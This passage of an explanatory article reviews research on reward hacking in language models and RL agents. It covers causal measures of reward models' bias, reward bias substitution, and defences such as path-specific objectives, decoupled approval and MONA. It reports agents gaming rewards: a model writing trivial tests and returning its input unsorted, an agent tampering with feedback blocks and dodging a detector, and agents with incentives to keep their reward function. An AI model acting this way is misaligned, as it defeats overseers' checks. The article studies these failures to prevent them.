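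Efthymiou and colleagues therefore measure where people put their effort. To find a feature's total influence on the score, they multiply the strengths of the arrows along each directed path and add up the results. Suppose a health programme gives one point per unit of cholesterol reduction, and a unit of effort on diet lowers cholesterol by half a unit. Diet then earns half a point per unit of effort, and medication earns a full point. If both are equally burdensome and the burden grows in proportion to effort, patients put all their effort into medication. They switch entirely to diet if the programme adds more than half a point for diet itself. If the burden grows faster than effort, patients may do some of each.

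Designing a scoring rule that steers people toward several desirable features at once is computationally hard in general, but easier for just one. People who don't know exactly how the rule works favour features whose weight they expect to be high and are fairly sure of, and these may not be the features the designer prefers.

Like the path test, this measure depends on the route as well as the result, but it differs in depending on where the path begins. Better diet and statins both raise the score by lowering cholesterol, so if cholesterol is the target, neither bypasses it. The path test can distinguish them only if the designer chooses diet as the target.

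Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) give a similar example from online video in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*. A clickbait title can make people genuinely more likely to click on a video. A platform that wants to promote videos people will click on gets that outcome, but a reputation for clickbait may put off its users and advertisers. Their model lets an outside party rate how desirable it is to change each feature, separately from how much the change affects the target.

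## Can reward gained along a bypassing path be measured in language models?

The path test requires mixed scores, which are hard to get from human readers. They are easier to get from a reward model, because a researcher can edit an answer or change part of the model's internal calculation, then rerun the model as often as necessary.

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another AI model preferred. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that answer 1 wins is

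1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels, which record what people chose but not why. If the better answers also tend to be longer, more confident or more agreeable, a reward model can fit the labels partly by rewarding length, confidence or agreement.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is longer, uses bold text and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". A reward model called FsfairX scored the wrong explanation slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

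### Where the unwanted feature sits in the graph

Causal graphs of this problem differ in where they place the unwanted feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* places it on a second path from the answer to the reward, like tone in the summary example, so a bypass is possible.

Song, Song and colleagues (*Causal Reward Adjustment*, 2025) study reward models that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. They treat features such as step length and stock phrases as a common cause of the reasoning and its score (reasoning ← stock phrases → score). This backdoor path makes the reasoning and the score correlate, but neither influences the other through it. Taken literally, the graph contains no bypass, because the only directed path from the reasoning to the score is the one the designers want.

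The common-cause graph describes the labelled examples the reward model learned from. In use, the reward model scores only the text, so a stock phrase can raise the score only by appearing there, and the model writing the text determines whether it does. For the path test, the phrase therefore belongs on a path from the action to the reward. The common cause explains how that path arose. The simulation of padding in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* includes both a common cause in the training data and a bypass in the trained reward model.

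*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) treats content and length as causes of the answer's text, which determines the reward. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph, with the intention behind the prompt in place of content. To apply the path test to either graph, we have to add the model's action as a cause of the unwanted feature. In the first graph, the path action → length → text → reward then bypasses content. Lu and colleagues assume that the unwanted features don't depend on the prompt, which is doubtful for length, since a hard question often needs a longer answer.

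### Changing one feature of the text

The simplest way to estimate a feature's effect on reward is to compare the average reward of answers with and without it. But the two groups may differ in other ways. A researcher could instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only that feature, but language models tend to change other things as well.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each text twice. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should not affect the reward, but typing errors lower it. One review with errors scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would wrongly suggest that the vowel had lowered the reward by 2 points. A second rewrite restored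 the vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero. As Reber and colleagues added more errors, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to it.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. The second assumption would fail for the invented reader if changing a summary's tone also changed its accuracy, because a confident tone raises the reward more when the summary is accurate.

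When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. They suggest that the reported preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. One reward model was designed partly to correct the length bias of another, FsfairX, but the improvement was smaller than it appeared in the simple comparison.

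A model's gain from a bypass can differ from the average effect of the feature involved. For the invented reader, a confident tone adds 3 points on average if half the summaries are accurate, though no single summary gains exactly 3. The model's gain also depends on how often it uses a confident tone and in which summaries.

Kim and colleagues test whether a reward model's preference between two individual answers is length-biased. They make longer and shorter versions of each answer, for example by adding or removing filler and repetition, and use a classifier to check that the meaning stays the same. If the reward model prefers answer A to answer B, they compare several versions of A with B, and A with several versions of B. If more than half of these comparisons reverse the ranking, they treat the original preference as length-biased.

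Kim and colleagues then retrain the reward model to prefer B to a version of A that has A's meaning and B's length. They also make versions of A with the same length but worse content, and train the reward model to prefer A to these. They report that this reduces length bias and that models trained with the new reward model write more concisely.

A reversal shows that length was enough to decide the ranking, but not how many points it contributed. The difference in score between A and its shorter version would be closer to a path-specific effect. Some of that difference might not come from a bypass, because removing repetition can make an answer better for the reader. Whether the points for brevity count as gaming depends on whether conciseness is part of the target.

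### Changing the reward model's calculation

Shinoda and colleagues leave the text alone and intervene inside the reward model. They look for neurons whose activity correlates with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. If m(x) is the neurons' normal activity for answer x and m* is the fixed value, the two quantities are:

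- **Total effect:** r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))
- **Controlled direct effect:** r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

With the neurons held fixed, the explanation with the invented hormone scored −3.1250 and the correct one scored −3.0625. The wrong explanation went from 0.0156 points ahead to 0.0625 behind, so the neurons' response to the two texts had shifted the comparison by 0.0781 points in favour of the wrong explanation.

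This comes close to literally measuring reward along a chosen path, but it is uncertain what the path carries, because a neuron that correlates with length may also respond to how thorough an answer is. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero, or using one answer's neuron activity for both answers, and kept the medians because they did best on benchmarks. Benchmark performance is a sensible basis for choosing a repair, but it doesn't establish the right baseline for a measurement.

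The RewardBench results suggest that the chosen neurons accounted for little of FsfairX's preference for long answers. The table shows how often FsfairX picked the better answer on this benchmark. The length penalty subtracts points for each character, and the length calibration estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate.

| Version of FsfairX | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
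|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Neurons fixed | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Length calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |

Fixing the neurons left the gap between the first two columns at about 17 points, while the penalty and the calibration roughly halved it. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method, unlike the other two, didn't reduce accuracy when the better answer was longer.

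The results were better when the researchers used reward models to label training data for other models. Llama 3 8B won 47.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after training on labels from a small reward model, and 50.1% when the researchers first repaired that reward model's neurons. With labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it won 49.6%. The average length of the answers hardly changed, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement. For Gemma 2, the same repair slightly lowered the win rate, from 57.2% to 56.6%.

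Song and colleagues also edited a reward model's internal activity. They began with steps that were mathematically wrong but scored highly, such as one requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which scored 0.973. They then looked for internal features that were more active in these steps than in others. To rescore a step, they set such a feature to each of its typical values in turn and averaged the resulting scores, weighted by how common each value was.

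This lowered the scores of the wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps. Editing random features did almost nothing. The researchers then tested three language models and two reward models, using the adjusted scores to choose among possible next steps. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. A reduction of 0.04 would still leave the impossible step with a high score, but a small change can matter when a search keeps only the four best partial solutions.

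Song and colleagues applied the divergence test when they labelled steps that scored high but were incorrect, so they had to judge outcomes before they could locate the path to block. A feature that is common in wrong steps also may not be stylistic. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the repair helps than that stylistic habits caused the errors.

### Learning which features are causes

*Factored Causal Representation Learning* tries to avoid naming the unwanted features in advance. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail.

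On maths problems similar to the training data, CausalRM picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model and 68.3% for the better of two more elaborate alternatives. Language models then solved 74.0% of the problems when trained with CausalRM, 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 72.5% with that alternative.

A test with a planted phrase gives more direct evidence about a bypass, because the researchers knew that the phrase had nothing to do with quality. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on similar examples, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7. In a separate test for length, CausalRM's average reward was almost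 the same for short and long solutions. This is weaker evidence, because solutions of different lengths may differ in quality and so may deserve different rewards.

The training method does not explain how CausalRM could identify which features are causes. The "causal" part learns whatever predicts the recorded preferences, and the second predictor is used to remove predictive information from the other part. If people reward a confident tone for its own sake, both steps favor encoding tone in the causal part. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part retains. This may have reduced the influence of the planted phrase, but the penalty doesn't distinguish causes from correlates either.

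Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that preference data alone can't establish which features deserve reward. Many reward functions fit the same choices, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. For example, if every longer answer in the data is also better, researchers can't tell from the labels whether length itself deserves reward. They also need interventions, trusted labels of quality, or something else that separates length from quality, such as an assumption about which relationships stay the same in new settings. Kim and colleagues' edited pairs provide interventions, but only if the edits preserve the content. Shinoda and colleagues' list of five features provides a human judgement about what shouldn't count toward the reward.

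Lu and colleagues add a different signal, which measures how well a program can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. It distinguished the original answer from a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones no better than chance. It seems to measure relevance more than quality. Adding it to a reward model's training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. However, a refusal to help with a dangerous request can look irrelevant to the prompt, so the researchers had to switch the signal off when it conflicted strongly with the preference label.

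### When no experiment can separate the paths

Some path-specific effects remain unknown even to someone who can run every possible experiment. Suppose a language model tutors students, who rate the lesson afterwards. The target is what they learn. A chatty style changes how much attention they pay. Attentive students learn more, which raises the rating, but they also enjoy the lesson more, which raises the rating directly. The two paths are:

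- style → attention → learning → rating
- style → attention → rating

The second path bypasses the target. To measure the gain along it, we need the rating a student would give if they were as attentive as under the chatty style but learned what they would have learned under the plain one. That rating depends on how attentive the same student would be under each style, but a student can take the lesson for the first time only once, so we can't observe both.

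*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls a variable like attention a recanting witness, because it has to behave as if the action had one value along one path and a different value along the other. A variable other than the action is a recanting witness if a chosen path leads from the action to it, and both a chosen path and an excluded path lead from it to the outcome. If there is such a variable, experiments can't determine the effect along the chosen paths.

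The proof constructs two models that give identical results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. We can adapt it to the tutor by imagining two worlds, each with three equally common types of student.

| Type of student | World 1: attentive to plain style? | World 1: attentive to chatty style? | World 2: attentive to plain style? | World 2: attentive to chatty style? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
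| First | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Second | no | yes | no | yes |
| Third | no | yes | no | no |

In both worlds, a third of students pay attention to the plain style and two thirds to the chatty one. Students learn only if they pay attention. They give a good rating if they learned something or paid attention, and half the time otherwise. Changing from plain to chatty then raises the share of good ratings from 2/3 to 5/6 in both worlds, a gain of 1/6.

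Now suppose attention affects the rating directly as it would under the chatty style, while learning stays as it would be under the plain style. In World 1, every type of student is attentive under one of the styles, so every rating is good and the gain along the bypass is 1/3. In World 2, the third type is never attentive, so 5/6 of the ratings are good and the gain is 1/6. An experimenter who controls style, attention and learning in any combination will see the same results in both worlds, so they can't tell which figure is correct.

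Avin and colleagues use the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their model, the drug can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics patients take for it. Experiments therefore can't isolate the part of AZT's effect on survival that doesn't go through antibiotics. They can isolate the part that doesn't go through painkillers, because the headaches AZT can cause affect survival only through the painkillers patients take for them.

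If there is no recanting witness, and no hidden cause affects two of the variables, experiments are enough to measure the effect. The summary example meets both conditions. Avin and colleagues also note that effects in linear models can be identified even with a recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) redefines questions about mediation so that future randomised trials could answer them, without combining two incompatible versions of the same case. It proves that this approach and the older one are closely linked unless there is a recanting witness.

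The obstacle is less serious for software. A researcher can run the same language model and reward model twice with the same random numbers, changing only the action, and observe each intermediate variable in both runs. This provides the information missing in the tutoring case. Rerunning the models doesn't help when the recanting witness is inside a person, as the students' attention is.

### Closing one bypass can open another

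Lamparth and colleagues show that even when researchers correctly identify length as a bypass and remove the reward for it, a model trained on the repaired reward may change in some other unwanted way. They call this reward bias substitution.

They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a reward model's score minus a length penalty as the reward. They used three penalty sizes, including zero, and repeated each run four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest penalty.

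| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the model's tendency to give in to the user didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy the same as before, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

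It is less certain that the model became more confident because confidence earned reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, since hedges make answers longer. Cutting them would make answers sound more confident even if the reward model ignored confidence. To show that the gain had moved to a new bypassing path, the researchers would have to measure how much reward the added confidence earned, for example with Reber and colleagues' double rewrites. Under either explanation, the loss of accuracy is a problem for a designer who only wanted shorter answers.

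Answer length and siding with the user may be linked in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A penalty for length could therefore favour siding with the user, although it didn't noticeably do so in the training experiment.

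Tests on a fixed collection of answers can miss such changes, because the result of training also depends on what the starting model tends to write. For example, removing the reward for a confident tone could make training produce more plainly worded answers. Whether flattery also becomes more common would depend on whether the starting model's plain answers tend to flatter the user. The reward model and its scores on the fixed collection would be the same either way.

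Lamparth and colleagues prove this point more generally. They construct four cases with identical results on the fixed collection, even for someone who knows the true reward of every answer in it. Only the starting model differs, yet the same repair succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, and does harm in the other two. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can distinguish these outcomes by examining what the model writes after training with the original reward and after training with the repaired one. This requires measuring both the true reward and the unwanted features that the repair did not target.

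| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues applied the length calibration that did best in the FsfairX table to five reward models. Across a whole benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Using the calibrated scores to pick the best of several answers to maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

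They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their standard. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the trained model but were published without the necessary measurements of other unwanted features. For the remaining thirteen, no one measured the true reward of the trained model's answers.

This criticism applies only partly to the causal repairs. Song and colleagues measured the accuracy of the solutions that their adjusted scores selected, and the tests of CausalRM included maths problems solved by models trained with it. These results are evidence that the target improved, whether or not the causal graphs are right. But the main tests of CausalRM's sensitivity to length and to the planted phrase examined the reward model, so they can't show whether the trained models became more confident or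 more flattering. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a model trained with that reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. Such a test can rule out substitution only among the measured features, so the gain could still have moved to an unmeasured one.

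## Can training remove the incentive to use a bypassing path?

A length penalty changes which outputs get high reward, and the agent may then learn another unwanted way to get it. A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and change how training credits actions, so that the agent gets no credit for influence along a chosen path. Farquhar and colleagues develop this idea in their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, and several older proposals against reward tampering are versions of it.

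### Scoring an action as if it had left something alone

The designer first identifies the delicate part of the environment, for which a good reward is hard to write. For example, ranking people's political beliefs may be unethical in itself. If the delicate part is the program that computes the reward, a penalty for changing it may be unenforceable, because the changed program might no longer apply the penalty. The difficulty can also be legal, since using a trading system to deliberately move a market price may be market manipulation.

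Call the delicate part Z. To score an action a, the designer chooses a default action a₀, works out how Z would have developed after a₀, and computes the total reward

U(a, Z(a₀)),

in which everything except Z responds to the actual action. Up to a constant, this is the path-specific effect of a with every path into Z switched off. The action can't change Z in this calculation, so an agent that maximises the result has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

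In the summary example, tone could be the delicate variable. With the plain guess as the default, training would score every summary as if its tone were plain, which turns the reader's formula into 4Y. An accurate summary then scores 4 in any tone, and a confident guess scores 0. This method changes only the score used in training. Unlike the editor in the earlier examples, it doesn't rewrite anything, so the reader still sees whatever tone the model uses.

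This method requires the designer to name the variables to ignore (Z), whereas the path test requires a target. If long summaries also score well, the path through length stays open until someone adds length to Z. The method can also cut paths that run through the target. Suppose again that getting the facts right makes a model write confidently. The path test credits all 8 points to accuracy, but an objective that ignores tone counts only 4.

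Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state:

- A policy baseline simulates how it would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how it tends to develop, without simulating any policy.
- A fixed state keeps it at its present value.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a good simulator. The filled-in value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because filling in what actually happened would result in ordinary reinforcement learning. Experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one time step, so the method needs a simulation or further assumptions.

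### The person on the path

In a small example, such an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route earns 10 if it is clear and 0 if the person is there. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing by itself, but it clears the short route.

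Farquhar and colleagues compare the agents on this reward and on a second one that subtracts 11 for the push. None of the agents receives the second reward in training.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with the harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pushes the person, takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

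The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state method. While the person is on the path, it evaluates every plan as if the person will stay there, so pushing gains nothing and the long way is best. The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then evaluates plans as if the person will stay in the river, so it takes the short way, which is now clear, even though it didn't try to clear it.

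In this simple case a designer could just penalise pushing. Path-specific objectives are for cases where nobody can write the penalty.

The example also shows that path-specific objectives can rule out a bad means whether or not it bypasses the target. If the target is reaching the ice cream before it melts, the standard agent achieves it, and the path from the push to the reward runs through the target. The push then isn't gaming, but it is a harmful way to reach the target, much as statins were a less desirable way to lower the risk of heart disease.

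### Drift without an incentive

In a simulated recommender, training creates an incentive to change people's tastes. A population of neural networks recommends 10 types of article to 10 types of user and earns a point for each click. Users who click become more active on the platform, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks whose users have become more predictable.

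Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as something the system may influence, since a platform may reasonably earn loyalty through good service. They then recomputed the scores for the selection step as if preferences had followed one of three baselines. The fixed state kept users' original preferences, the policy baseline used the preferences that random recommendations would produce, and the state baseline assumed that each user would like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

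All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Preferences still drifted, even under random recommendations, because users in this simulation grow to like what they see. Accurate recommendations shifted preferences faster because they show users the same topics more often.

The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut through fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. But the content that interests a person most might also radicalise them, in which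 case a recommender with no incentive to radicalise people could still do so just by recommending well. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, although one example is enough to show that it is unstable.

### Not trying to influence, and trying not to

If drift itself is the problem, a designer can penalise it. An impact measure compares the world after the agent's action with a baseline, such as the world in which the agent does nothing, and subtracts points for the difference. Ward and colleagues write in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that an agent with an impact penalty tries not to influence the user's preferences, while an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them.

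An impact penalty still gives the agent an incentive to control whatever the penalty measures. An agent that loses points whenever preferences depart from the baseline may try to keep users from developing new interests. On the river path, suppose the person is about to walk on. If the penalty measures distance from the person's starting position, the agent has a reason to hold the person in place. The path-specific agent has no such reason, and it takes the short way once the person has left. However, Ward and colleagues point out that path-specific objectives don't help with echo chambers and other feedback loops that arise without an incentive. Adding an impact penalty would help with those but bring back some of the bad incentives.

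A penalty's effect depends heavily on its details. For example, an agent that tries to prevent every irreversible change might stop a person from eating. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure deviation from it. Its proposed penalty compares the states still reachable with those that would have been reachable had the agent done nothing at the latest step. It avoids three bad incentives that the paper identifies, though there may be others.

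*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method that penalises actions for substantially changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many goals probably affects the true one too. The paper replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use, which gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur. Like other impact measures, this limits the size of an agent's effects but doesn't distinguish them by causal path.

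### Holding the reward function still

In reward tampering, the delicate state is the reward function. One way to cut the unwanted path in the rocks-and-diamonds diagram, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, regardless of how that function might later change. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation in their 2021 paper on tampering, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work. In the terms of path-specific objectives, this method uses a fixed state.

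The diagram shows that a new reward function at step 2 would change what the agent does then, which affects the states that the agent at step 1 cares about. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its present reward function. On the grid, where the starting parameters wrongly reward rocks, it avoids both the parameter tiles and the user, and collects rocks forever. An agent could instead plan as if it will keep following its present reward function, even though it won't. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the user's correction and then gathers diamonds.

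One assumption behind the result is that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems could inspect the reward function, the agent might benefit from changing it to look more cooperative. The second agent's indifference to changes also means that it won't protect its reward function from accidents.

Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline instead. The agent maximises the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this reward function would reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds and gains nothing by changing the actual parameters.

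Such an agent can plan for corrections before they arrive, but it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. It also has an incentive to find out what the reward function would have been, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do this by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes decoupled approval, which needs only a small change to a standard training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training reinforces only the rated action.

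Suppose that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In standard training, the rating is for the action the agent took, so honest work gets 1, tampering gets 10, and training reinforces tampering. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time, and the rating is for a second action chosen independently of the one it took. Half of all ratings then include the extra 10 points, whichever action is being rated. Honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the true difference of 1 remains.

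Uesato and colleagues prove the general result that if the rating of action k is its true value plus a corruption c that doesn't depend on k, then c has no effect on the average update to the policy. The proof fails if the corruption raises the ratings of some actions more than others. For instance, an agent that persuaded its supervisor to admire a confident tone would raise the ratings of confident answers but not plain ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet their condition.

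The method was tested in a 3D game where the agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them. Returns count the apples the agent actually collects.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
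| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by tampering, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental knocks. Decoupled approval kept tampering equally low. In another pair of agents with a different learning method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

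Most of the improvement, however, appeared even without decoupling. The approval agents optimised only the rating of their next action, whereas the standard agent maximised its rewards over the whole episode. An approval agent without decoupling tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't seek them out. The experiment also made good approval easy to get, because the ratings came from a network that had learned from the true rewards.

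The more obvious approach, training an agent against a tampering detector, can fail. The detector recognised tampering by a standard agent that it hadn't seen before, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Cutting off the later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make short-sightedness the main idea. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with

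the immediate reward + the expected later rewards,

and MONA credits it with

the immediate reward + an overseer's approval.

The approval reflects how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

According to the paper's Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the state it produces, every later state, and all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent has a control incentive over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over anything later. The proof uses only the diagram. Under ordinary training, a directed path leads from the action through each later state to a later reward. Under MONA, later rewards are no longer utility nodes for that action, so those paths don't end at anything the agent maximises.

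A path-specific objective requires someone to specify which variable is delicate. MONA cuts every path through future steps, good or bad, and relies on the overseer to restore the good ones, so it can block a bypass nobody has thought of if the bypass takes more than one step.

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The model could therefore bypass the intended outcome by writing easier tests, which would raise the program's reward without improving the program.

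With ordinary training, the model learned the exploit, and after about 500 steps it was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the reward for the program was not used to train the model's choice of tests. The model earned less training reward but did better on separate tests of whether its programs worked, and it solved the sorting task by sorting the list. Both methods used the same rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the MONA models also tried the exploit during training but did not learn it. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn, and the researchers think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

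Farquhar and colleagues also tested longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a grid of 16 squares with two boxes. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. With exact planning, gaming became more common as the agent looked further ahead. Blocking the camera takes several moves, so making it harder to block let an agent look further ahead without learning to game.

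*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural network agents, using data that the original team released. Ordinary training ended with a gaming rate of 91.5% and an intended-behaviour rate of 7.7%, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, though they don't come from a new full-length run. The original team also started MONA from an agent that always gamed, and the agent unlearned the behaviour, so MONA does more than steer agents away from discovering the exploit.

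The approval in these runs came from a policy that already did the task as intended. In a test closer to practice, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict gaming, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run had no gaming, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to game. The result shows that approval from a weak overseer can be uninformative. It remains unclear whether longer training would bring the gaming back.

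### What the approval may depend on

The theorem holds only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving an action, this creates a new path from the action through later states to the approval, which restores the old incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues tested for gaming in a loan-decision experiment by changing a variable the model was forbidden to use and checking whether its decisions changed. The decisions changed after ordinary training but not after MONA. The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with a frozen copy of the model that finished the task, and used its score as the approval. The forbidden variable began to affect decisions again because the model had learned to write its first step so that the frozen copy would complete the exploit.

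Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Approval is safest when overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them, but this also restricts the agent most. A less strict overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task and adds up the actual rewards is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a prediction that uses no outcomes can fail. If the overseer bases approval on a prediction market, traders might notice a hidden exploit and bet on a high reward without mentioning that the exploit was unintended.

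This dependence on foresight limits what MONA can learn. AlphaGo's 37th move would have been hard for it to learn, because the experts who might have approved the move didn't see its point. MONA can still improve on the experts to some extent. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for agents whose gaming people can no longer detect.

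### Gaming in a single step

MONA doesn't prevent gaming that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. The model in the summary example acts only once, so there are no later rewards to cut off, and MONA doesn't change its incentive to adjust tone. An objective that ignores tone would remove that incentive, but someone would first have to identify tone as a problem.

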